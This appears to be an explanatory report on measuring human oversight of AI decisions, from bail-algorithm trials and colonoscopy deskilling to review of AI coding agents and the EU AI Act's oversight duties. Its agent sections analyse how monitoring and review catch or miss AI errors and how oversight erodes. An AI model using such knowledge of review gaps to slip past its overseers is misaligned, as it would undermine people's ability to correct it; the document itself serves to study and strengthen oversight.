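The judges' error rate without the score could be anything from 16% to 38%, yet the evaluator can say that the score raises it by one percentage point. (The published article prints one step of this argument with a sign reversed. The 2024 version of *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* has it right, and so does the final formula in both.)

The same counts work when the two errors differ in seriousness. If a needless detention does k times as much harm as a wrongful release, then

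change in harm = (change in wrongful releases) − k × (change in harmless people released)

which here is −10 + 20k per 1,000 defendants. The score does more good than harm only if a needless detention is less than half as bad as a wrongful release.

So far the example ignores chance differences between the halves, which are large. With 1,000 cases in each half, the one-point difference has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. A court would need nearly 90,000 cases in each half to detect a real one-point difference reliably.

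The method also depends on several assumptions.

- Chance decides whether the judge sees the score, and every case could fall into either half.
- The score affects what defendants do only through the judge's decision. A judge who tells a defendant that the computer considers him dangerous breaks this assumption if he then behaves differently.
- Seeing the score in one case doesn't change the judge's decision in another.

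The method requires no assumption about why judges decide as they do, which is a considerable advantage because judges often act on information that isn't in the data.

### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues used the method on a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation of cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a payment. Cash bail is milder than detention because some people pay it and go free, so the equivalent of a needless detention here is needless cash bail.

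The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases and uses interim data on about 40% of the cases in the trial. The percentages below come from the published counts.

| | Judges without the PSA (943 cases) | Judges with the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge disagreed with the PSA | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| PSA recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA recommended a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
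| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when they saw it (standard error 2.0). They set cash bail about as often as before, so the PSA mainly changed which defendants had to pay.

Showing judges the PSA recommendation had no detectable effect on how often they were wrong. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the counts imply a margin of roughly six or seven percentage points either way before any statistical adjustment, so the PSA could have helped or harmed by a few points without being detected. The best rule the researchers found for choosing when to show judges the recommendation would have reduced errors by only about one point.

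The PSA alone recommended cash bail in 36% of cases and would have imposed it needlessly in many more cases than judges did. Whether that makes it worse overall depends on how bad needless cash bail is compared with a wrongful release. With new crime as the outcome, judges without the PSA were clearly better if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad. At lower weights, the data didn't settle which was better. The PSA alone wasn't clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100.

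Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It too set needless cash bail more often than the judges did. That result is dated, since it covers one early model given one prompt, but the method is still useful. An evaluator can test a new AI on an old trial's data if the AI can produce a recommendation for every past case.

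*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the trial's final report, which covers hearings from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, signature bonds fell from 58% of cases to 45% when the PSA was available. But the share of all defendants who committed new crimes did not differ significantly between the PSA group (28%) and the other group (27%), and neither did missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

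Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may not have separated risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County. Bail may also have little effect, as they estimate that it changes the behaviour of only about 5% of people.

If that estimate is right, judges could lower their error rates by getting better at identifying risky defendants, without preventing any crime. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues counts cash bail as correct whenever the person would have offended after a signature bond, even if they would also have offended after cash bail. The researchers acknowledge that their method considers only what would happen on release, and that accounting for outcomes under both decisions generally requires stronger assumptions.

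The trial may also have violated the assumption that the score affects outcomes only through the bail decision. Prosecutors and defence lawyers also saw the score, and the formula recommended levels of supervision as well as bail. If judges ordered more check-ins for people they released, those people might have behaved differently. The nearly identical outcomes show no sign of a large effect of this kind.

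### Bounding what the judge adds

A trial like this measures what the AI adds to the human. To measure what the human adds to the AI, an evaluator has to know how the AI would have done alone. In Dane County a judge decided every case, so the data can only put bounds on what the judges added.

Take the 1,000 defendants whose judges saw the score, and split them by what the AI recommended.

| | AI recommended release (660) | AI recommended detention (340) |
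|---|---|---|
| Judge released, no incident | 480 | 120 |
| Judge released, then an incident | 100 | 50 |
| Judge detained | 80 | 170 |

Where the judge and the AI agreed, they made the same errors, which cancel out when comparing the two. Where the judge released people against the AI's advice, the outcomes are known. Following the AI in those cases would have prevented 50 wrongful releases but added 120 needless detentions, a net increase of 70 errors.

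That leaves the 80 people the judges detained and the AI would have released. If all 80 were harmless, the AI alone would have made 80 fewer errors on them, and if all 80 would have caused an incident, it would have made 80 more. Overall, the AI alone would have made between 10 fewer errors and 150 more, so the judges' net contribution is between −1 and +15 percentage points.

The other half of the trial can narrow this range. Suppose that, without the score, judges released 110 people whom the AI had recommended for release and who then caused an incident. The two halves are alike, so the 660 people in the table should also include at least 110 who would cause an incident. Only 100 of these were released, so at least 10 of the 80 detained would have caused one. The AI alone would then have made at least 10 more errors than the judges, whose net contribution is therefore at least +1 point.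 An evaluator can sometimes establish that oversight helps without knowing by how much.

When both errors are equally serious, the range from a single group is twice as wide as the share of cases in which the judge detained someone against the AI's advice. In Dane County, that share was 7.4% when judges saw the PSA, so those cases alone would give a range about 15 percentage points wide. The range is very narrow for a reviewer who almost never overrules a lenient recommendation, but she can also contribute little by being stricter than the AI.

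### Leaving some cases unreviewed

To replace the range with a single figure, an organisation has to let the AI's output take effect without review in some randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that researchers can add a group of such cases to the design.

It doesn't have to cover every kind of case. In the example, the only missing information concerns people whom the AI would release and the judge would detain. The court could therefore leave unreviewed only a random sample of the AI's release recommendations, and judges would still examine every recommendation to detain. Suppose that 660 people whom the AI recommended releasing went unreviewed, and that 520 caused no incident and 140 did. Compared with the table, this implies that 40 of the 80 people the judges detained against the AI's recommendation were harmless and 40 were not. The AI alone would have made 70 more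 errors than the judges, so the judges' net contribution is +7 points.

This makes the experiment easier to defend in some fields. A bank could let a random sample of the AI's loan approvals go through without human review. It would risk some money, but it wouldn't refuse anyone a loan for the sake of the experiment. Borrowers who can't repay may also suffer, so the bank should limit the size of these loans. An insurer could do the same with small claims that the AI approves. Leaving denials of medical care unreviewed would be much harder to justify.

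An unreviewed sample is reasonable when the law allows an automated decision, mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, and there is real doubt about whether review helps. Bail decisions meet few of these conditions. The organisation should decide in advance how many errors would end the experiment. Where a mistake could be severe, it can have a second person check each unreviewed decision before the decision takes effect, but the organisation then learns only what that person thinks was right.

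The sample may need to be large. In the running example, the AI is right 90% of the time and the reviewer raises this to 91.3%. Detecting that improvement reliably would take about 7,900 reviewed cases and 7,900 unreviewed ones, even if the organisation learned every outcome. If the organisation can find out the right answer regardless of what it decides, perhaps by having a specialist recheck a document, it can compare A with D on the same cases and doesn't need an unreviewed group.

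### Estimating the value of overrides from existing records

Most organisations have never run a randomised experiment, but many have years of records. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates the value of overrides from 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended for release and released 54% of those it recommended for detention.

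A judge may override an algorithm because she prefers to release more people, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the disagreement, the researchers compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 15% of those miss court or are arrested again. The algorithm would instead release the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If 13% of that group would have missed court or been arrested again, the judge's choices raise the misconduct rate by two percentage points.

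She detained some of the people in that low-risk group, so the 13% isn't in the records. The researchers can estimate it by comparing lenient and strict judges, because the court assigned cases almost at random among the judges on a shift. Suppose that, among defendants below the same risk cutoff, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 12.5%. A straight line through those two points gives 13% for a judge who releases everyone. The researchers repeat this estimate at many cutoffs.

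On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. In a survey, the judges who outperformed the algorithm gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money problems, while the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. The more skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise for a court to identify the best ones and keep only them.

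These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where the PSA alone did worse than the judges. This may be partly because the two studies tested the algorithms differently. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA by its actual recommendations, so its frequent recommendations of cash bail counted against it. Angelova and colleagues let the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks defendants. A court's algorithm could rank people well but use a threshold that is far too strict, and the court would need both tests to find out. The algorithms and cities also differed.

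Inferring the value of overrides from records takes stronger assumptions than a randomised trial does.

The method works only if judges receive comparable cases. Angelova and colleagues checked that defendants' recorded characteristics were balanced across judges on the same shift. The method would fail in an office where the most experienced reviewer takes the hardest files.

The researchers must assume that the trend among real judges continues up to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. Most judges in this city released most low-risk defendants, so the trend doesn't have to extend far, and several ways of extrapolating it gave similar results. Without this assumption, the detained defendants might all have behaved well or all badly, and the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0% to 98%.

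**Objectives.** This measure reflects judges' skill only if they are trying to achieve what the evaluator measures. The law in this city lets them consider only the risk of misconduct, and the results were similar for missed court dates, new crimes and violent crimes taken separately. But judges may have other motives. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow detention recommendations just before the vote, with little change in misconduct, and returned to normal soon afterwards. A judge who detains someone to avoid a bad headline will look unskilled by this measure, even if she understands the risks well.

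Records can also show how much an AI changes people's decisions. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change the consequences a judge faces for a decision, perhaps because a judge who followed one is blamed less if the defendant reoffends. If so, agreement with an AI can rise even when its advice gives the judge no new information.

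### When using the AI changes the reviewer

All these comparisons assume that a person's unaided judgement stays the same, but a doctor who has worked with an AI for a year may judge differently without it than she did before. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this possibility.

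They recommend measuring four effects. Suppose a hospital tests four groups of similar doctors on the same day, a year after it introduced an AI.

| Past year | Today | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Never used the AI | Without it | 80% |
| Never used the AI | With it for the first time | 86% |
| Always used the AI | With it | 83% |
| Always used the AI | Without it | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is what the AI does for someone who has never used it before, 86 − 80, or +6 points. The *habituation effect* is the change from long use, 83 − 86, or −3. Together they make the *global effect*, which compares always having the AI with never having it, 83 − 80, or +3. The *skilling effect* compares the unaided judgement of people who have just lost the AI with that of people who never had it, 76 − 80, or −4, which is a loss of skill.

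A trial that switches the AI on and off at random from case to case, as in Dane County, can't separate these effects, because everyone in it has used the AI. If using it on half of the cases had the full effect on habits and skill, the trial would compare 83% with 76% and show a benefit of 7 points. The true benefit of having the AI is 3 points, and the other 4 appear only because the doctors have become worse without it.

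Habituation can also make a trial understate the benefit. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's scenarios, the more doctors use the AI, the more likely they are to agree with it, whether or not it is right. If the AI is right 90% of the time and constant use makes doctors 10 percentage points more likely to agree, their accuracy eventually rises by 8 points. A trial that shows the AI in half of the cases would measure a gain of only 4 points. The scenarios assume that doctors lose no skill. In practice, the distortion from skill loss could partly cancel the one from habituation.

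Wang and Baiocchi address this by randomising people instead of cases. Some people always have the AI, some never do, others start using it at different times, and the rest have it from the beginning and lose it at different times. At each point, the evaluator can estimate the skilling effect by comparing people who have just lost the AI with people who haven't yet used it, and can estimate the other three effects in a similar way.

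This "stepped double wedge" design needs many decision-makers. In simulations of growing agreement, it estimated the global effect more accurately overall than case-by-case randomisation did only with at least about 175 decision-makers when the habit was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak. Few hospitals have that many radiologists. A smaller organisation may have to accept some bias in its estimate of the overall benefit, and it then has no simple way to measure skill loss.

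The design also assumes that the AI stays the same throughout and that colleagues don't influence one another. Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that language models don't meet the first assumption, since they can adapt to each user. Colleagues who share an office will probably talk about the AI, so the evaluator may need to randomise whole departments.

The AI alone is a more stable baseline for measuring oversight than the unaided human, because an AI that nobody updates stays the same. A reviewer's net contribution over the AI alone can change only if her decisions or the cases change, and an organisation can track it from month to month without finding people who have never used the AI. The human baseline can shift because people get bored or lose skill. If the hospital measured its doctors' unaided accuracy after the year of use, it would get 76% instead of 80%, and doctors with the AI would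 look more impressive only because the baseline had fallen.

### Evidence of skill loss

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed without it. Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, reports that the study took place at four Polish centres that began using AI routinely in late 2021.

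According to HMP Global Learning Network, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those done without AI afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Patients' age and sex had a large effect on detection, but after adjusting for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after exposure to AI.

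This observational study compared two periods, so it doesn't isolate the skilling effect. That would take a group of doctors who had never used the AI, observed over the same months. Without one, other changes that winter, such as in the doctors' workload or which patients came in, could have contributed to the decline. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, who gives several reasons to doubt that AI alone caused it.

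The data end in March 2022, only a few months after the AI arrived. That seems quick for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing things out, a habit that would be easier to reverse. Patients would have been no better off, but the remedy would be regular practice without the AI rather than retraining.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. An editorial in an endoscopy journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a "reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Wang and Baiocchi call the evidence on deskilling "nascent" and say that how to measure deskilling rigorously is an open question. Both outcomes are plausible, since a doctor who uses software that points out growths she has missed could get better at finding them or stop looking for them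 herself.

An organisation that gives an AI to all its staff at once has no one without it to compare them with, so it loses the chance to find out how the AI has affected them. It can keep some of that chance by testing people's unaided judgement beforehand and giving the AI to different teams at different times.

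## Measuring oversight of AI agents

The measures so far assume that the AI produces one output per case, which a person accepts or changes. An AI agent works through a long task in many steps, using tools to read files, run commands or send messages. Suppose a company asks an agent to fix a fault in its billing software. The agent reads the code, edits four files, runs the tests, tries another fix when one fails, and releases the new version. The person overseeing it has no single recommendation to override, so she contributes through her instructions, the actions she approves or refuses, her interruptions and her review of the finished work.

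Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code. In a typical session, the person writes about four prompts. The agent responds to each with about 10 actions on average, and sometimes over 100, and writes about 2,400 words. Checking everything in a typical session would mean reviewing roughly 40 actions and nearly 10,000 words.

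### What carries over from single decisions

Net contribution means the same thing for agents, but an evaluator often can't calculate it from a single run. If the overseer stops the agent at step 5, nobody sees what it would have done at step 6.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains when an evaluator can test different review rules on a saved set of agent runs. This works if a person reviews only finished work, because her decision can't affect how the agent produced it. If she can intervene midway, each rule changes the run itself, so the evaluator has to run the agent again under each rule, with a real or simulated overseer.

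| For a single decision | For an agent |
|---|---|
| Net contribution | Difference in payoff between runs with and without the person |
| Catch rate | Share of the agent's mistaken steps that the person stops or repairs in time |
| False rejection rate | Share of sound steps that she blocks or undoes |
| Override rate | Rates of refused approvals, interruptions and rework |
| Judgement recorded before seeing the AI's answer | The plan or next step she would choose before seeing the agent's |
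| Weight of advice, responsibility score | Usable at one decision point, with no direct equivalent for a whole run |

The break-even formula no longer converts a catch rate into a net contribution, because some catches may achieve little. For example, an overseer may catch a wrong message only after the agent has sent it to customers, or catch a coding mistake that the agent would have found two steps later, when a test failed.

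### Actions, checkpoints and finished tasks

An evaluator has to decide whether to count actions, checkpoints or finished tasks, and the choice can greatly change how much a reviewer appears to contribute. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions per task and gets each one right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are independent and it never corrects them, it completes 67% of tasks without a mistake (0.99 to the power of 40). A reviewer who fixes half of the mistakes and adds none raises accuracy per action from 99% to 99.5%, and the share of tasks completed without a mistake from 67% to 82%.

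Actions are plentiful and easy to log, so they suit questions such as whether a reviewer blocks dangerous commands. But most actions are trivial, and a series of individually reasonable actions can produce the wrong result.

A checkpoint is a moment when the task could go in different directions, such as when choosing a plan or just before a release. Checkpoints are the best unit for measuring influence because the person can record her own choice before seeing the agent's. The coin-toss trial with professional analysts measured the agent's influence at similar points.

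The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment of this kind, which compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. The article describes the score both as how often Claude chose a better step than the researcher and as how often it matched the researcher's judgement. If Claude's step was better 64% of the time, a researcher overseeing it could have improved on its choice in at most 36% of cases. If the two merely agreed 64% of the time, the score doesn't show who was right when they disagreed.

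Finished tasks are closest to what an organisation cares about, but it has to define success first. Chatrath and colleagues let the definition cover the process as well as the answer, so a correct medical verdict can still fail if the agent skipped a required check. Finished tasks are also the right statistical unit for claims about future tasks. Fifty tasks with 40 actions each provide 50 independent observations, not 2,000, and ten runs of the same task still count as one task.

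### Comparing runs with and without review

The cleanest comparison is to run the agent on the same tasks with and without a reviewer, starting from identical copies of the files. The agent may behave differently each time, so the evaluator should repeat each task several times. In live work, where copying the starting point is usually impossible, the organisation can randomly assign tasks to run with or without review, and limit the unreviewed ones to actions it can undo.

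Success, harm, time and cost need separate records because review can improve some and worsen others. The figures below are invented.

| Average per task | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 80% | 86% |
| Harm from mistakes | $12 | $5 |
| Reviewer's time | None | 6 minutes |
| Time to finish | 30 minutes | 50 minutes |

If a successful task is worth $50, the extra successes are worth $3 per task and the review prevents $7 of harm. At $60 an hour, the reviewer's time costs $6, which leaves a gain of $4. But the agent also has to wait for her. If each minute of delay costs 30 cents, the 20 extra minutes cost another $6, and review makes the company $2 worse off.

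Serious harm is often too rare to show up in a few hundred tasks. An evaluator can make it more common by running the agent in a test environment with planted hazards, such as a command that would delete a customer database. This test shows how the reviewer handles those hazards, but the evaluator still has to estimate how often they occur in real work.

### What approval and interruption rates show

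Coding agents can ask permission before they act, and users can turn these requests off. According to BestHub's *AI Agents*, which summarises Anthropic's usage data, new users let Claude Code run fully automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Interruption rates also rose with experience, from about 5% to about 9%.

People may be moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something looks wrong, or from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in Baum and Laux's terms. Like an override rate, an interruption rate doesn't show why people intervene. It could rise because users pay closer attention, the agent makes more mistakes, or users change their minds about what they want.

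BestHub also reports that 73% of the agents' tool calls had some human involvement, which could mean anything from careful review to a reflexive click. Only about 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email, were irreversible. If a company required approval only for those, its staff would have to review about 8 of every 1,000 actions.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic has argued against requiring approval for every action, saying such rules add friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells an agent, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but it could still be right. In an invented example, an agent takes 600 actions, 12 of them mistaken, and a reviewer with one hour would have six seconds to check each action.

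| How the reviewer spends the hour | Actions reviewed | Time for each | Mistakes among them | Catch rate | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 600 | 6 seconds | 12 | 25% | 3 |
| Reviewing actions that a rule selects | 60 | 1 minute | 8 | 75% | 6 |
| Reviewing a random sample | 60 | 1 minute | 1.2 | 75% | 0.9 |

The rule might select every action that is irreversible or involves payments. It doubles the number of mistakes caught per hour because the tenth of actions it selects contains two-thirds of the mistakes. More time per action isn't enough on its own, since the random sample does worst. The random sample would beat approving everything only if the six-second catch rate were below 7.5%, which is possible if approval has become automatic.

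The rule can also be the worse choice if it misses the most dangerous mistakes. The reviewer who checks every action catches about one of the four mistakes that the rule doesn't select. If each of those four does more than four times as much harm as a mistake the rule selects, checking every action prevents more harm.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) predicts that when an agent takes many actions, auditing a sample will catch more errors than approving each one. The prediction applies to agents that may act alone only within preset limits, mainly where people can undo the action or its consequences are small. Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis and reports no new experiment. Judging by the paper's invented numbers, the result would depend heavily on how the auditor chooses the sample. A small random audit is still worth adding because it can reveal mistakes that the selection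 rule misses.

### How much a review has to achieve

Chatrath and colleagues' framework, READY, applies a similar idea to finished tasks. The organisation sets a target for how often the final result must be right, then looks for the cheapest rule for choosing which of the agent's outputs a person reviews. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

reliability = (1 − s) × p + s × r

where s is the share of outputs that go to a reviewer, p is the success rate of those accepted without review, and r is the success rate of those that a person reviews.

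The researchers tried the method on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each of 16 AI systems gave an answer and stated its confidence, and answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician. The researchers chose the level on half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system passed only if it still met the target after an allowance for chance.

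OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of the questions correctly by itself, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of its answers and Sonnet 5 needed review of 29.6%. Systems with similar accuracy can differ this way when one's stated confidence better indicates which of its answers are wrong. A company that compared only their accuracy would miss this difference in reviewers' workload.

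These percentages depend on an assumption about the reviewers. READY can use the measured outcome of each review, but the study didn't have outcomes for every case, so it set r at 90%. This also capped reliability at 90%, however good the agent was. The value of r may be optimistic, because reviewers see the cases the agent was least sure about. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, people also tended to struggle with the questions the AI got wrong. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that r can change with the selection rule, since a stricter rule may send harder cases to review.

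They therefore also calculate a break-even value, the lowest r at which the arrangement still qualifies. Suppose an organisation reviews 30% of outputs and the other 70% are right 78% of the time. To reach 76% overall, before any allowance for chance, r must be at least

(0.76 − 0.70 × 0.78) / 0.30 ≈ 71%

If reviewers get only 65% of their cases right, reliability is about 74% and the arrangement misses its target. The organisation can test reviewers against the break-even value, provided that the test cases are as hard as those the rule sends to review. It has to rerun the agent after any material change to the model, its tools or the kind of work. If only the target or the estimate of r changes, it can recalculate from the saved runs.

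### Checking the conditions for good review

A poor review score doesn't show what went wrong. Ghanem, who writes about agents that build, defend and test software, lists seven conditions for effective review and something to measure for each.

| Condition | What to measure |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can do the task unaided | Catch rate on seeded errors without the AI's help, at regular intervals |
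| There is enough time | Typical review time against the time available, and the length of the queue |
| The reviewer has the necessary information | Missing items in decision records |
| The reviewer forms a judgement first | Share of decisions with a judgement recorded beforehand, and how often it differs from the AI's |
| The reviewer stays alert | Catch rate on seeded errors over time, and the override rate against the AI's known error rate |
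| The reviewer is independent of the team that builds or runs the AI | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Someone can stop the system | Time taken to stop it in drills |

The two catch rates are the most informative because they show what reviewers actually find. The other measures help to explain a low score.

Ghanem argues that someone who never overrides an AI with a known nonzero error rate isn't really reviewing. That is too strict for small samples. If an agent makes one mistake in 1,000 actions, there is an 82% chance that 200 actions contain no mistakes, in which case a careful reviewer would have nothing to override.

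Ghanem also proposes detecting shared blind spots by dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the agent's errors by their miss rate on errors from an independent source. If a reviewer misses 60% of the agent's errors and 40% of the independent ones, the ratio is 1.5. He developed the ratio mainly for AIs that check other AIs, but it also applies to a person whose view the agent has shaped. A value above 1 may only mean that the independent errors were easier to find, so the evaluator should first match the two sets for difficulty.

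### Who led the work

Some measures try to divide a whole piece of work between the person and the agent. In the study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic had an AI model read each transcript, list the meaningful decisions and attribute each one to Claude or the user. The study separated planning decisions (what to do) from execution decisions (how to do it). On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

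It makes sense to measure planning and execution decisions separately because a combined figure would depend on how many small decisions the model happened to list. In a session with 3 planning decisions and 12 execution decisions, a user who made 2 of each would have made 27% of the total, but she might still have determined everything that mattered about the result. The method also relies on the transcript, so it can miss a user silently checking the agent's plan.

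Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Models can rate far more work than people could read, but they may share a bias. Ghanem cites research in which language models favoured their own output as judges. People could check for this by rating a sample themselves, with the names removed. If the raters and their instructions stayed the same, the rise since February is probably more reliable than the 26% itself, because a constant bias would affect both months.

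Even an accurate figure would not mean that people contributed the other 74%. Some of that work may have had no clear leader, and people also supervised the part that Claude led. One good decision to abandon a Claude-led project could matter more than a month of human-led work. The figure describes who directed the work. Measuring the net contribution of human supervision would require knowing how the same projects would have turned out without it. Anthropic's post rightly treats the oversight of agents as a separate measurement.

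The AI-led share of projects can also rise when people do as much as before. Suppose a team completes 100 projects a year, and then agents add 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have attempted. The AI-led share rises from zero to 26% (35 of 135), although the team still leads its 100 projects. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly objects to measuring the fraction of work that AIs do, because having AIs changes which work a company takes on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes, among other things, tracking how researchers spend their time, which would help show whether agents had replaced people's work, added to it or turned researchers into reviewers.

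Outsiders currently have little evidence for checking such estimates. The research organisation METR had extensive access to Anthropic to study a related question, how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected information that could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor measures like the 26%.

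### Do agents make their overseers worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent designs weaken the oversight they depend on. Agents produce plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them. Agents also ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they are approving. Users do less of the work themselves, so they lose track of its current state and, over time, lose some of the skill they would need to take over. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop, because developers commonly train models on human feedback, which could come to include careless approvals.

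Some of the paper's evidence comes from people who oversee agents. In one set of cited interviews, experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts could easily let errors through, but interviews can't show how many. Much of the remaining evidence concerns chatbots and older forms of automation, and the research on skill loss is mixed. The paper makes a good case that the danger is real, but it doesn't measure how quickly people get worse at overseeing agents.

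Anthropic's usage data offer some evidence that losing expertise would matter. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success that could be verified from the transcript, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and correcting Claude counted as a sign of expertise, so part of the gap may come from how Anthropic measured it.

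Mitchell and colleagues recommend interfaces that slow people down at important moments and help them keep track of what the agent is doing, along with training, job rotation and practice. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) tested how far a better interface can help. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as the tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive, felt cut off from students and colleagues, and couldn't see whether their feedback made any difference.

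In the final weeks, the researchers made six changes to the interface. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to concentrate on, which made the work more stimulating, and sharing cases gave them a sense of community. But the tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, with some reason, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality first and the team used it to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can give overseers a sense of impact if they never see what their interventions change.

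The study shows that design can improve the experience of oversight, but it doesn't show that the tutors caught more errors. It had no comparison group, and the changes came at the end of term, when the tutors were also more experienced. The tutors also reviewed past conversations, which is easier to do at one's own pace than supervising an agent while it edits files. So the study doesn't refute Mitchell and colleagues or confirm that their remedies would work.

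A direct test would randomly assign overseers to either the usual approval requests or a redesigned interface, then measure each group's catch rate on seeded errors and its false rejection rate over several months. Half of each group could also learn what happened after each intervention. If catch rates fell under both interfaces but held up among those who received feedback, companies would do better to report results to their overseers than to redesign the screen.

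## Judging a claim that human oversight works

Organisations that use AI often say that a human reviews every decision. This can be true whether the reviewer corrects many errors, creates more errors than she corrects, or signs without looking. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, cites research in which people initially trusted an AI more after hearing that a human was in the loop. That added trust is misplaced if the human's oversight is ineffective.

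An auditor, regulator or manager should therefore find out whether the organisation is claiming that reviewers have the authority to change decisions, that they influence decisions, or that they improve them. European law contains tests of all three kinds, and each kind requires different evidence.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

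- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for faults;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much, a tendency known as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it, for example with a stop button.

The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

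None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) starts them on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes. Technical standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI has appeared, on quality management.

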